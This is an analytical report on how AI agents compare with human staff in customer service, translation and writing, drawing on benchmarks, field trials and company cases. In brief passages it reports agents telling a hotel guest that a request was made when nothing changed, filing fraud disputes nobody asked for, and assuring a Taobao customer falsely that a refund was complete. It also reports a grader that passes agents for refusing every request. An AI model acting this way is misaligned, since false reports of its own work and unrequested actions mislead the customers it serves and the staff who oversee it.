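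Whether customers know they are talking to a machine can matter as much as its skill. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019), which Choi and colleagues summarise, AI callers offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal. The AI callers did as well as proficient human callers when customers weren't told they were talking to a machine, but disclosing this at the start of the call cut the success rate by 80%. Customers who knew also rated the caller as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Since the offer was the same, the loss came from what customers believed about the caller. The experiment is now old, and people may react differently after several years of talking to language models.

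Surveys suggest that people see advantages in both human and AI agents. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) compared how 3,514 people in eleven European countries reacted to human and AI debt collection. Participants found human contact fairer and were more inclined to return a favour after it, but they also felt more stigma. They considered AI more efficient and trusted the two equally. The weaker reciprocity towards AI fits the broken promises in China, although the survey measured attitudes, not payments.

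Two experiments with newer systems favour machines more clearly. *Voice AI in Firms* (Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment in which a recruitment firm assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse, but applicants it interviewed received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after 30 days. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

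The other experiment bears on the claim by Choi and colleagues that people may keep an advantage in persuading others to make a sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That is strong evidence against a general human advantage in asking for money, but it doesn't settle the matter for lenders. A donor can give once and forget the conversation, whereas the borrower in China still had a year of payments to make.

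Firms publish favourable figures of their own, which are harder to interpret. In *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026), an article in the Swedish outlet Realtid, the technology chief of the digital bank Lunar says that 80% of customer sessions end without a human and that 70% of those get the top satisfaction rating, a higher share than when people answered everything.

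Lunar measured this itself, and the two groups of customers weren't comparable. Suppose human agents, before the change, got top marks on 75% of easy sessions and 40% of hard ones, and a fifth of sessions were hard. Their overall score would have been 68%. An AI agent that then handled only easy sessions and got top marks on 70% of them would score higher overall, even though people did better on easy sessions. The 80% is also a containment rate, so it includes any customers who gave up. Lunar's figures make it unlikely that most customers dislike the AI agent, but they can't show that it does the work better than a person would.

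### Success once and success every time

Field experiments take years, so most of the evidence on current models comes from simulated service work. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the family of tests that produced the telecom and banking scores above. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed fewer than half of the original airline and retail tasks.

They also measured consistency with pass^k, the probability that a model completes the same task in all of k attempts. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's score for eight attempts was below 25%. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. If eight customers bring it the same request, it will more likely than not fail at least one of them.

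In practice, failures cluster on certain tasks. A model that completes every task nine times out of ten averages 90%, but it gets about 43% of tasks right eight times in a row, a measure called pass^8. A model that always completes nine tasks in ten and never the tenth also averages 90%, and its pass^8 is 90%. The number of failed contacts is the same, but in the second case the firm can identify the kind of request the model always fails and send it to a person.

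Models can be reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others, as Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* shows. The company ran 12 models 20 times on each of 507 service and business tasks. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have completed about one task in 5,000 all 20 times. It actually completed 128 of the 507 tasks all 20 times, failed every attempt at 45, and completed the other 334 only some of the time.

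Two models with the same average success rate can differ a lot in how consistently they complete the same task. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 both succeeded in about 38% of Microsoft's runs, but Opus was right all 20 times on about 70 tasks and Kimi on only 16. Kimi solved more tasks at least once, but that is little use to a customer who gets a single attempt. A firm that wants to hand over some kinds of request completely would do better with Opus.

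On average across the models, in 77.5% of failed runs the model did not recover after a software tool returned an error or a search found nothing. Sometimes the customer cannot see the failure when it happens. In one of Microsoft's examples, an AI agent tells a hotel guest it has added a request for a quiet room, but the booking is unchanged, and the guest finds out on arrival.

### The latest scores

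Scores in late 2026 depend heavily on the kind of work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 tasks involving customer records, strictly checking that each system changed the right records and left the others alone. Success rates ranged from 64% to 84%. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models and uses *τ²-Bench* to decide where to send requests, publishes current results from that test for airline support.

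| Simulated work | Best success rate | Date | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records in nine business domains | 83.6% | October 2026 | Cao |
| Airline bookings, changes and refunds | 80.0% | November 2026 | OpenRouter |
| Service and office tasks in five domains | 65.4% | August 2026 | Microsoft |
| Bank support with 698 internal documents | 51.3% | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis |

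Performance varies widely between domains, which the averages don't show. In Microsoft's test, GPT-5.2 completed 70% of the retail tasks but only 22% of those in car insurance, so a retailer and an insurer could reach opposite decisions about using it.

On airline support, cheap models come close to the best. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 80.0%, and cost $0.39 per task, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash scored 77.9% at $0.015 per task. If the 2.1-point difference were real, GPT-5.1 would be worth its higher price to an airline that loses more than about $18 on each failure. But MiMo's score varies by about 1.5 points between runs, so the two models may be equally good.

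Consistency has improved on bank support too. The best model of March 2026 completed 25.5% of the tasks on one try, but only 9.3% on all four tries. Shi and colleagues later tested GPT-5.5, which completed 37.4% on one try and 20.6% on all four. GPT-5.5 searched the bank's documents less often than GPT-5.2 but more precisely, and searched again when the customer brought up something new. Weaker models tended to search once at the start and rely on what they had found. Many models also took steps that nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card.

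Some of the remaining failures come from faults in the tests. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Researchers have since corrected many tasks, but *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of the benchmark, still finds some that no model can solve. OpenRouter gives an example of overly literal grading, in which a model that reports a saving of $23,552.50 fails because the checker looks for "23553".

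Other faults inflate the models' scores. When an agent should refuse a request, OpenRouter's checker checks only whether the booking is unchanged. An AI agent therefore passes in these cases even if it refuses every request it gets or transfers every such customer to a person. An airline would consider it terrible service to refuse everything, and it would save no money by transferring these customers to staff.

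The larger problem in comparing models with people is that these tests grade models against an answer key and include no human scores. Human agents also forget steps and misread policies. A model that scored 80% would be ahead of experienced airline agents if they scored 75% on the same tasks, but far behind if they scored 95%.

### Which gaps have closed

The gap between models and people is probably now small for simple text requests, provided the rules are short and the model has the tools it needs. The best models complete nearly all of the simulated telecom tasks, and even cheap ones handle most airline requests. A firm that rejected a chatbot for such work in 2024 was judging models from the generation of GPT-4o, which failed more than half of the comparable tasks.

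On the phone, how well AI performs depends on the task. The AI interviewer in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment asked questions and kept applicants talking at least as well as a human recruiter. Voice agents that had to carry out a service task did much worse. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement traces many of their failures to the identity check, where one misheard letter in a name or email address blocks every later step. Sierra builds customer-service AI agents, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. In a quiet setting with no interruptions, the best voice agents came close to a non-reasoning text model, which completed 54% of tasks. Much of their shortfall against reasoning models therefore came from having to reply at once. That gap may have narrowed since these tests.

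People no longer seem to have an advantage in one-off persuasion, given the results on donations. The evidence on debt collection is less settled, because the gap was measured with scripted software from 2021 and 2022. In *Everyone is unique*, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen language models on simulated debt negotiations, and the models mostly struggled. But their own specially trained model only matched GPT-4o, which is now two generations old, and simulated borrowers have no money to lose. A lender today could reasonably expect a current model to do better than the automated callers in Choi and colleagues' study, but would still need to track payments over the following year to know whether borrowers had become less willing to pay.

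The gap between automated agents and people is most likely to persist in work like bank support, where a request depends on many documents and the order of the steps matters. The best model still fails nearly half of those simulated tasks. Trained bank staff would probably do better on requests they handle every week, and a bank can check this by giving its staff a sample of the same cases.

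## Splitting the work between a chatbot and a smaller human team

In customer service, the chatbot usually answers first, and a person steps in only if the answer isn't good enough. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats this arrangement as the standard case. The firm can then employ fewer agents, but the quality of its service also depends on how contacts pass from the chatbot to those agents.

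### One contact, step by step

A customer of Taobao, a shopping site run by the Chinese company Alibaba, paid 653 yuan for a product and got a refund of only 598. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the chat in which the customer complained, first to an AI agent and then to a person.

Taobao's software first classed the contact as a standard problem that the AI agent could take. Such sorting can send a contact to the wrong place, as phone menus often do. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model chatbot, built by the British bank NatWest, that questions customers to decide whether they are reporting fraud, a scam or a disputed payment. In about 3,000 simulated conversations, GPT-5 sorted cases 30.6% more accurately than the old phone system. The gain was 16% when the bank's own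 specialists tested the chatbot. The paper gives only the improvement, so it is unclear how many customers would still reach the wrong team.

Next, the chatbot tries to solve the problem. The AI agent on Taobao guessed at the customer's question, apologised, and replied from its script that the refund had gone through and there was no problem, although the refund was for less than the customer had paid. If the customer had given up then, the chat would have counted as contained.

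In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) work out when a model should hand a case to a person. If a person costs c_l and a wrong answer costs c_w, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c_l/c_w. In the earlier example, where an agent costs $6 and a failure costs $26, the threshold is 77%. For the bank that loses $66 on each failure with a mortgage customer, it is 91%.

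Models don't follow this rule by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight of them on tasks such as approving loans and moderating comments. GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases when its expected accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. With a threshold of 77%, GPT-5-mini would handle too many cases itself and GPT-5-nano would escalate too many. The models also overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

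Instructions help a model decide when to escalate to a person. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking a person, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87%. But they also gave it an estimate of how accurate its prediction was likely to be, which a chatbot handling a refund dispute doesn't have.

Some firms therefore leave the final decision to ordinary code. In the customer-service system that *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes, the message-routing software can propose an escalation, but fixed rules determine whether it happens, based on the number of clarifying questions and requests for a human. NatWest uses a second language model to spot customers who need a person, for example because they seem vulnerable. In tests it found more than 90% of them, so it could still miss almost one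 in ten.

According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce now pass on the conversation history when they transfer a customer to a human agent, and Intercom's Fin can add a summary. Dada and colleagues, whose interviews date from 2022, assume that a chatbot can make only cold transfers, which is out of date. None of the three products checks whether the agent has understood the problem. A summary can also repeat the chatbot's mistake. On Taobao, the agent might have read in the summary that the refund was complete.

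The agent who took over the Taobao chat confirmed the order number, found a service fee that the customer hadn't claimed, and refunded the rest. The customer was grateful, but a chatbot's failure can still hurt the firm later, even after an agent fixes it. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. The others will presumably ask for an agent next time, even for a request the chatbot could handle.

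### Why customers go straight to the queue

Customers who can choose often avoid a chatbot even when it would save them time. In experiments reported in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025), participants chose between queueing for an agent who always solved the problem and starting immediately with a chatbot that might fail and send them to the queue. Participants had to sit through some of the waits they chose before they could leave.

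Someone who only wanted to save time would have picked the chatbot's route in 5.5 of every 11 decisions. In one version, the researchers removed the labels "chatbot" and "live agent" and made both stages certain, so the routes differed only in having one stage or two. Participants still picked the two-stage route in only about 4.4 of the 11 decisions. They picked it less often when the outcome was uncertain, and adding the labels back reduced its use further only when the waits were long. People avoided the chatbot's route mainly because they might be transferred and didn't know how long it would all take, and much less because the first stage was a machine.

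A firm can therefore attract customers to its chatbot without improving the model. When waits were short, participants preferred a chatbot that told them when it had no solution to one that always offered something. When waits were long, showing the average total time for each route helped. A firm can also move customers up the queue after the chatbot has failed them. Kagan and colleagues calculated that if these customers wait 10% less than those who go straight to an agent, more people try the chatbot first and staffing costs fall by 11.5–14.7%. The calculation extrapolates from paid participants who waited a minute or two, so the exact saving is uncertain.

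### The gatekeeper model

Dada and colleagues build such reactions into a model of the whole service desk. The firm makes three choices:

- how many first-line agents to employ, possibly none
- how long an agent keeps trying before passing the customer to an expert
- what share of requests the chatbot can solve, possibly none

Customers see the resulting waiting times and chances of a transfer, then choose the agent, the chatbot or neither, so poor service costs the firm money by reducing the number of customers. In the numerical examples, a minute with an expert bothers customers twice as much after a cold transfer, and 1.25 times as much after a warm one, as a minute with the first agent or the chatbot.

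A firm pays each human agent a wage for every period worked. A chatbot costs a·(100p)^b, where p is the share of requests it solves, a scales the cost, and b is greater than 1. The cost rises steeply with p because each further percentage point covers rarer and more complicated requests. If b is 2.6, a chatbot that solves 90% of requests costs 17 times as much as one that solves 30%. If b is 3, it costs 27 times as much.

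The best design depends on both costs. Each cell of the table gives the number of first-line agents and the chatbot's success rate.

| Cost of the chatbot | Low wage | Medium wage | High wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, rising slowly | 2 agents, 83% | no agents, 90% | no agents, 90% |
| High, rising slowly | 3 agents, 52% | 1 agent, 56% | no agents, 59% |
| Low, rising fast | 4 agents, 28% | 2 agents, 29% | 1 agent, 29% |
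| High, rising fast | 7 agents, no chatbot | 2 agents, 21% | 1 agent, 21% |

"No agents" means no first-line agents; experts still take whatever the chatbot can't solve. When they published the model, Dada and colleagues considered the lower three rows more realistic. Language models have probably moved many firms towards the top row, because they can handle a wide range of requests without separate training for each. A bank with complicated products may still be near the bottom.

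The case with a medium wage and a cheap chatbot whose cost rises fast shows where the profit comes from. An agent's first attempt solves 70% of requests. A second attempt always works but takes two and a half times as long, so the firm can have its agents pass on every customer they fail to help on the first attempt instead of trying again.

| Design | First-line agents | After a failed first attempt | Profit per period |
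|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 3 | cold transfer | 1.70 |
| Chatbot only | 0 | – | 2.11 |
| Chatbot added, nothing else changed | 3 | cold transfer | 2.40 |
| Chatbot added, more patient agents | 3 | agent tries again | 2.70 |
| Chatbot added, fewer agents | 1 | cold transfer | 2.76 |
| Best design | 2 | agent tries again | 2.82 |

The chatbot solves only about 30% of requests in all of these designs, yet adding it while keeping all three agents raises profit by 41%. It relieves the agents of enough contacts that they have time for a second attempt, and the better service attracts more customers. Dismissing one agent then adds only 0.12 to profit. Dismissing all three lowers profit to 2.11, because every customer the chatbot fails to help goes to an expensive expert by cold transfer.

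Two of these designs earn almost the same profit but treat customers very differently. A firm earns 2.76 if it keeps one agent and passes on every difficult case, and 2.70 if it keeps all three agents and has them see each problem through. The difference is so small that profit alone gives the firm little reason to choose the worse service.

The model assumes, however, that somebody notices every failure and passes it to an expert who solves it. It omits customers who leave with a confident wrong answer, like the one on Taobao who was told there was no problem. If a chatbot solves 29 of 100 requests, the model assumes the other 71 reach an expert. If 20 of those 71 customers instead believed a wrong answer and left, the firm would pay for 20 fewer expert contacts, and its service desk would look more profitable than it is.

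### A trial with 647 agents on Taobao

Alibaba tested such a split in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 302 human agents to work with an AI agent, and Wang and colleagues compared them with 345 who worked as before. Their data cover 680,676 chats, from two weeks before the test began to 17 days after. The AI agent used a language model and followed the same written procedures as the human agents. It took only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. The human agents watched it work, took over when necessary and handled all other chats.

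| Effect of introducing the AI agent | Length of chat | Repeat contacts within 7 days | Rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats the AI agent could take | −15% | +2.3 points (unclear) | −0.41 |
| Other chats | −2% | +0.2 points (unclear) | +0.09 |
| All chats | −3% | +0.3 points (unclear) | +0.06 (unclear) |

"Unclear" marks effects too small to distinguish from chance. Customers got faster answers from the AI agent but liked them much less. The agent may also have solved fewer problems. The margin of error for the change in repeat contacts runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of five points, and Wang and colleagues found a clear rise of 2.5 points when they analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day. Across all chats, 43% of customers came back within a week.

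The AI agent's average combines chats with very different results. Wang and colleagues grouped the agent's chats by whether a person took over and why, and matched each chat with a similar one that a person had handled alone.

| What happened | Share of the AI agent's chats | Length of chat | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request beyond the AI agent's abilities | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
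| Software detected a frustrated or distrustful customer | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The human agent stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

When the AI agent met a request it couldn't handle, a person could step in and fully make up for the failure, but the conversation took longer. With angry customers, the firm spent 50% more time on the chat, got a much lower rating and was more likely to hear from the customer again.

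Improving how humans take over chats would still recover only a small part of the lost satisfaction. Weighted by their share of chats, conversations that nobody took over account for about two-thirds of the fall in ratings, and those with angry customers for less than a fifth. Customers served only by the AI agent came back no more often than usual, so they seem to have disliked the way it talked to them, even when it solved the problem. The software dates from May 2024, so the way it talks to customers may have improved since.

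### Why people rescued some chats and not others

The software usually detected anger late in the conversation, after several useless replies. It detected requests beyond the AI agent's abilities much earlier, when most customers were still fairly calm. The people who took over sent angry customers 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical failure. According to a language model's ratings, they also asked angry customers fewer useful questions, offered less specific solutions and took the initiative less often, but showed about as much empathy as in other chats.

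Wang and colleagues interpret this as learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba paid a fixed rate for each chat of the kind the AI agent could take, so a worker who spent ten more minutes calming an angry customer in one of these chats earned nothing extra. Pay for other chats also depended on quality.

Agents who stepped in unprompted did so early and then put in about as much effort as they did after a technical failure. Ratings still fell, but by 0.52 points rather than 0.93, and fewer customers seem to have come back. This is probably because the customer was still willing to listen and the agent still thought the chat was worth saving.

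The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of stepping in early, though. Agents chose which chats to take over and may have picked the more promising ones. The matching used the customer's first message, so it could not account for customers who got angrier later. Some customers who became angry with the AI agent would have become angry with a person too and given low ratings anyway. The overall fall of 0.41 points doesn't have this weakness, because it is based on the random assignment of agents.

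Human agents who worked with the AI agent got slightly higher ratings on the chats they handled themselves. They switched to other conversations less often and spent about six seconds less away from each chat. Because these chats made up 94% of the total, the small gain in ratings outweighed the large drop on the chats the AI agent took. If both effects stayed the same size, overall ratings would be lower than without the AI agent once it took more than about 18% of chats. The gain might grow as the AI agent took over more work, but only if the firm let its human agents keep some of the time saved.

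A firm could instead have some agents only supervise the software. They might notice problems sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the software had already annoyed, which adds to the agents' strain.

### Cutting staff in line with containment

Alibaba kept its agents during the trial, but a firm that wants to save wages has to decide how many to let go. If it cuts staff by the share of contacts the chatbot handles alone, it will have too few agents when the chatbot takes the short contacts and leaves the long ones. *Why You Should Embrace the Complexity of Longer Talk Time*, a trade-press article from Call Centre Helper, describes this shift towards longer contacts as the normal result of automation. British averages don't yet show it. *MaxContact Highlights 'Perception Gap' Between Stable KPIs & Rising Customer Frustration* reports a survey of 300 contact-centre leaders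 in which the average handling time stayed at 7.8 minutes from one year to the next. Averages may hide the change while chatbots take only a small share of contacts.

The effect on waiting times follows from a formula that the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published in 1917. Call Centre Helper's *Erlang C Formula* explains how to use it. Let A be the hours of work that arrive each hour and N the number of agents. The probability that a caller has to wait is

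P = X / (X + Y), where X = (Aᴺ/N!) · N/(N − A) and Y is the sum of Aⁱ/i! for i from 0 to N − 1.

The average wait is P · T/(N − A), where T is the average length of a call. As A approaches N, the wait grows without limit.

Suppose a firm gets 400 calls an hour. Half are simple and take 2¼ minutes, and half are difficult and take 3¾, so the average is three minutes. A chatbot then handles all the simple calls, and the firm halves its staff from 28 agents to 14.

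| Situation | Calls per hour | Minutes per call | Agents | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 400 | 3 | 28 | 1.4 seconds |
| What the firm expects | 200 | 3 | 14 | 7.8 seconds |
| What happens | 200 | 3¾ | 14 | 89 seconds |
| With three more agents | 200 | 3¾ | 17 | 8 seconds |
| 20 contained customers an hour call back | 220 | 3¾ | 14 | 14 minutes |

Even if calls had stayed the same length, the wait would have grown from 1.4 to 7.8 seconds, because a small team is less able to absorb a sudden rush. The longer calls raise it to a minute and a half. The firm needs 17 agents to get the wait it expected, so it can cut 39% of its staff instead of half. It needs 20 to restore the original wait.

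Problems the chatbot leaves unsolved do even more damage. If one in ten of the customers it handles without an agent calls back, and these calls take as long as the others, 14 agents receive 13¾ hours of work every hour and have almost no slack. At Australia's Commonwealth Bank, calls rose in 2025 after it announced job cuts tied to a voice bot.

The real wait would be shorter than 14 minutes because many callers hang up, which Erlang's formula doesn't account for. Lecture notes from the Technion, a university in Israel, describe an overloaded call centre at a long-distance phone company. Callers waited 72 seconds on average on a Saturday, when the company answered 81% of calls, and 376 seconds on a Sunday, when it answered 24%.

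## Replacing writers, translators and illustrators

A publisher can check a machine-written article before any customer sees it, whereas a chatbot's replies usually go out as soon as the model has written them. Checking an article also takes less time per reader. If an editor spends two hours on an article that 20,000 people read, that is about a third of a second per reader, but an agent who checked every chatbot reply would use up much of the time the chatbot saves.

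An error that the editor misses, though, reaches all 20,000 readers and may not be noticed for months. Someone who follows a wrong explanation of loan interest may never find out what went wrong. A firm can also check only what it understands, so an editor who knows nothing about pensions can correct the grammar of a pension guide but leave in its false claims.

### Full replacement, post-editing and volume

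Some firms publish a model's text or images with little or no editing. This suits material that few people look at closely and that does little harm when wrong, such as a short company profile or a decorative image.

*Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of translators, describes clients who run a text through an AI tool and then send the result to a translator for post-editing. These clients regard the translation as mostly finished and pay for "fixing" it. One translator felt pressure to use AI to work faster than their own quality standards allowed.

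Payment by the word makes post-editing riskier for the translator than for the client. Suppose a translator charges 10 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour, earning $40. If the client pays 5 cents a word for post-editing, the translator has to correct 800 words an hour to earn the same. That may be possible with a good draft, but comparing every sentence of a bad one with the original can take as long as translating it. The translator then earns $20 an hour, while the client still saves half. The translator can keep earning $40 only by checking less carefully, and a client who can't read the language won't notice.

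A firm can also keep a few people and have them publish far more. It may save nothing on wages, but each text costs less, so it becomes worth publishing texts that would never have earned enough to cover a writer's pay.

### What a published error costs

In an invented example, a personal-finance website pays a freelance writer $250 for an article and an editor $50 for an hour's work on it. A model writes a draft for $1. The editor can skim the draft in half an hour, for $25, or check every claim in two and a half hours, for $125. Serious errors remain in 2% of the human articles, 20% of the skimmed drafts and 5% of the checked ones.

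| Per article | Human writer | Model, skimmed | Model, fully checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | $300 | $26 | $126 |
| Total if an error costs $200 | $304 | $66 | $136 |
| Total if an error costs $1,000 | $320 | $226 | $176 |
| Total if an error costs $10,000 | $500 | $2,026 | $626 |

The same break-even rule applies as in customer service, except that the publisher can also pay for more hours of checking to improve quality. Skimming is cheapest if an error costs less than about $670, a full check if it costs between $670 and $5,800, and a human writer if it costs more. If an error costs the website 5 cents per reader because some readers don't come back, the cheapest choice is to skim articles with fewer than about 13,000 readers, fully check those with up to about 116,000, and hire a writer for the rest.

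The table assumes that both kinds of article attract the same audience. Suppose instead that a human article earns $400 from advertising and a checked model article earns $200. Ignoring errors, the human article then makes a profit of $100 and the model article $74, so a website that needs only one article should hire the writer. But a website with $3,000 to spend would make a profit of $1,000 from ten human articles and about $1,700 from 23 checked model articles, as long as the twenty-third model article attracts as many readers as the first.

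### Freelance orders after ChatGPT

Changes in demand show up quickly on freelance platforms because clients order one job at a time. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Relative to the others, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%. Designers and illustrators had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared.

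The average freelancer in the data earned about $200 a month on Upwork, so a 5.2% loss is roughly $10 a month. The true loss was probably larger, because Hui and colleagues could see only freelancers who still had an active profile in April 2023, which leaves out anyone who had given up by then.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted job posts instead of freelancers' jobs and found a much steeper fall. They used 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to the news site The Decoder. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that software could easily do fell by 21% compared with posts for jobs that need more manual work. Image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17%. The remaining jobs in the easily automated group were more complex and paid better, so clients' spending may have fallen by less than the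 number of posts.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, review these studies along with several others. One of them, by Teutloff and colleagues, sorted about 3 million posts from January 2021 to September 2023 by the skill they asked for and compared each skill with its earlier trend. The research institute CSH's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?* gives its results for particular kinds of text.

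| Work | Fall in job posts | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Writing "About Us" pages | 50% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Writing in general | 30% | Demirci and colleagues |
| Translation, Western languages | 30% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Translation, other languages | about 20% | Teutloff and colleagues |
| Image creation | 17% | Demirci and colleagues |

Total demand for freelancers kept growing in Teutloff and colleagues' data. Orders for machine-learning work rose by 24% and orders for AI chatbots nearly tripled, but copywriters would have to learn this kind of work to benefit.

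ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of a weaker economy. Firms that need to save money may cut marketing texts first, with or without AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also describe an older study of Google Translate by Yilmaz and colleagues, which is less affected by this problem because Google added the tool to different language pairs at different times. Orders for ordinary translations fell by 13–20% after it arrived, while orders for creative ones didn't change. Machine translation was therefore already replacing human translators before large language models, but only in ordinary work, where it was good enough.

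Hui and colleagues found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the most successful freelancers on Upwork lost more than others after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT may have narrowed the gap between average and good writers, giving clients less reason to pay for the good ones. Lysyakov and Viswanathan found the opposite on a platform for design contests. After it introduced an automatic logo generator, many lower-ranked designers left, while the best continued in the more demanding contests. The results may differ because the logo generator could handle only simple orders, whereas clients could try ChatGPT on any writing job.

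### What firms spent by 2025

The platform studies end in 2023, when the models were much weaker. Stevens (2026) followed firms' spending until the third quarter of 2025 in *Payrolls to Prompts*, using payments made through Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. All the firms had bought work on freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022, but by the second quarter of 2025 more than half bought none. The platforms' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

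Some of these firms would have stopped anyway, since many freelance orders are for a single project. The data begin in 2021, too late to show how many firms normally stop within three years. They also cover all work on the platforms, including programming, so they can't show how much writers or illustrators lost.

To estimate the saving, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had used them little. The heaviest users spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance spending, and the next group spent 30 cents more. The 3-cent figure probably exaggerates the saving. Stevens ranked firms by their spending in one quarter of 2022, so a firm in the middle of a large project would count as a heavy user and then cut back when the project ended. The calculation also leaves out AI tools from Google and Microsoft and the wages of staff who write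 the prompts and check the results. In the invented example above, the model's draft costs $1 and the full check $125, so counting only AI spending would miss nearly the whole cost.

None of this shows that writers as a whole have lost work on the same scale. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, in which AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among early-career workers. The effect is probably earliest and strongest in freelance work, because firms can easily stop ordering it.

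### CNET finds the errors afterwards

In the winter of 2022–23 the technology site CNET published 77 machine-written articles explaining personal finance. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click on it to learn that software was involved (Fortune, 2023). After the news site Futurism revealed the practice and found errors in one article, CNET reviewed the rest and corrected 41 of the 77, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Editors also changed some articles because of plagiarism.

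CNET said that only a small number of the articles needed substantial corrections and that many of the others had minor faults, such as an incomplete company name. So the rate of serious errors was well below the 53% of articles that were corrected. But CNET checked the articles thoroughly only after publishing them, so it had to pay for the editors' time and was also embarrassed. Thorbecke reports in *Plagued with errors* that CNET paused the tool.

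It is hard to tell how much of the damage to CNET's reputation came from the software. According to the technology site TechPowerUp, Wikipedia editors argued that they should no longer accept CNET as a reliable source. But their trust in CNET had been falling since the publisher Red Ventures bought it in 2020. The software is also nearly four years old, and a current model would make fewer mistakes explaining compound interest. Someone would still need to check its work, and CNET's experience suggests that publishers tend to check too little until an outsider finds an error.

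### Duolingo accepts "small hits"

Few firms have said as openly as Duolingo, a language-learning app, that they will accept lower quality to move faster. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told staff in a memo, reproduced in Willison (2025), that the company would be "AI-first". It would "gradually stop using contractors to do work that AI can handle" and give a team new staff only if the team couldn't automate more of its work. Von Ahn mainly argued that Duolingo needed AI for speed, since producing enough material for more learners would take decades without it. Fortune reported that he preferred "occasional small hits on quality" to moving slowly.

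Many users objected. Duolingo told Fortune that its learning experts guide the work and that its content has to meet the CEFR, an international standard for language ability. In August 2025 von Ahn said he had not given enough context. He told the New York Times that Duolingo had never laid off a full-time employee and did not plan to. According to Fortune's report on that interview, the number of contractors would continue to vary with the company's needs. He had clarified the policy without reversing it, since his statement about layoffs did not cover contractors.

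Outsiders can't easily tell whether the courses got worse. In July 2026 the site Android Authority asked its readers about a recent overhaul of the courses, which had moved some learners to unfamiliar material and sent others back to old lessons. More than half of respondents were unhappy, but most did not intend to leave (Horne, 2026, *Survey shows Duolingo’s latest course overhaul has a majority of users disgruntled*). The poll was open to anyone and concerned the overhaul rather than AI, but it suggests that Duolingo can annoy many of its users without losing them. If so, small losses of quality cost the company little revenue.

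### One editor, 600 stories

Fortune has used AI to publish more stories. Nick Lichtenberg, an editor there, often uploads press releases or analysts' notes to AI tools, has them write an article, then edits and publishes it. In six months he produced more stories than any colleague did in a year, and AI-assisted stories brought in nearly 20% of the magazine's web traffic in the second half of 2025. Roush (2026) quotes these figures from the Wall Street Journal in *This Fortune journalist is cranking out content using AI*. By the spring of 2026 Lichtenberg had used AI for at least 600 stories. The Journal's editor-in-chief praised Fortune's approach in a private email.

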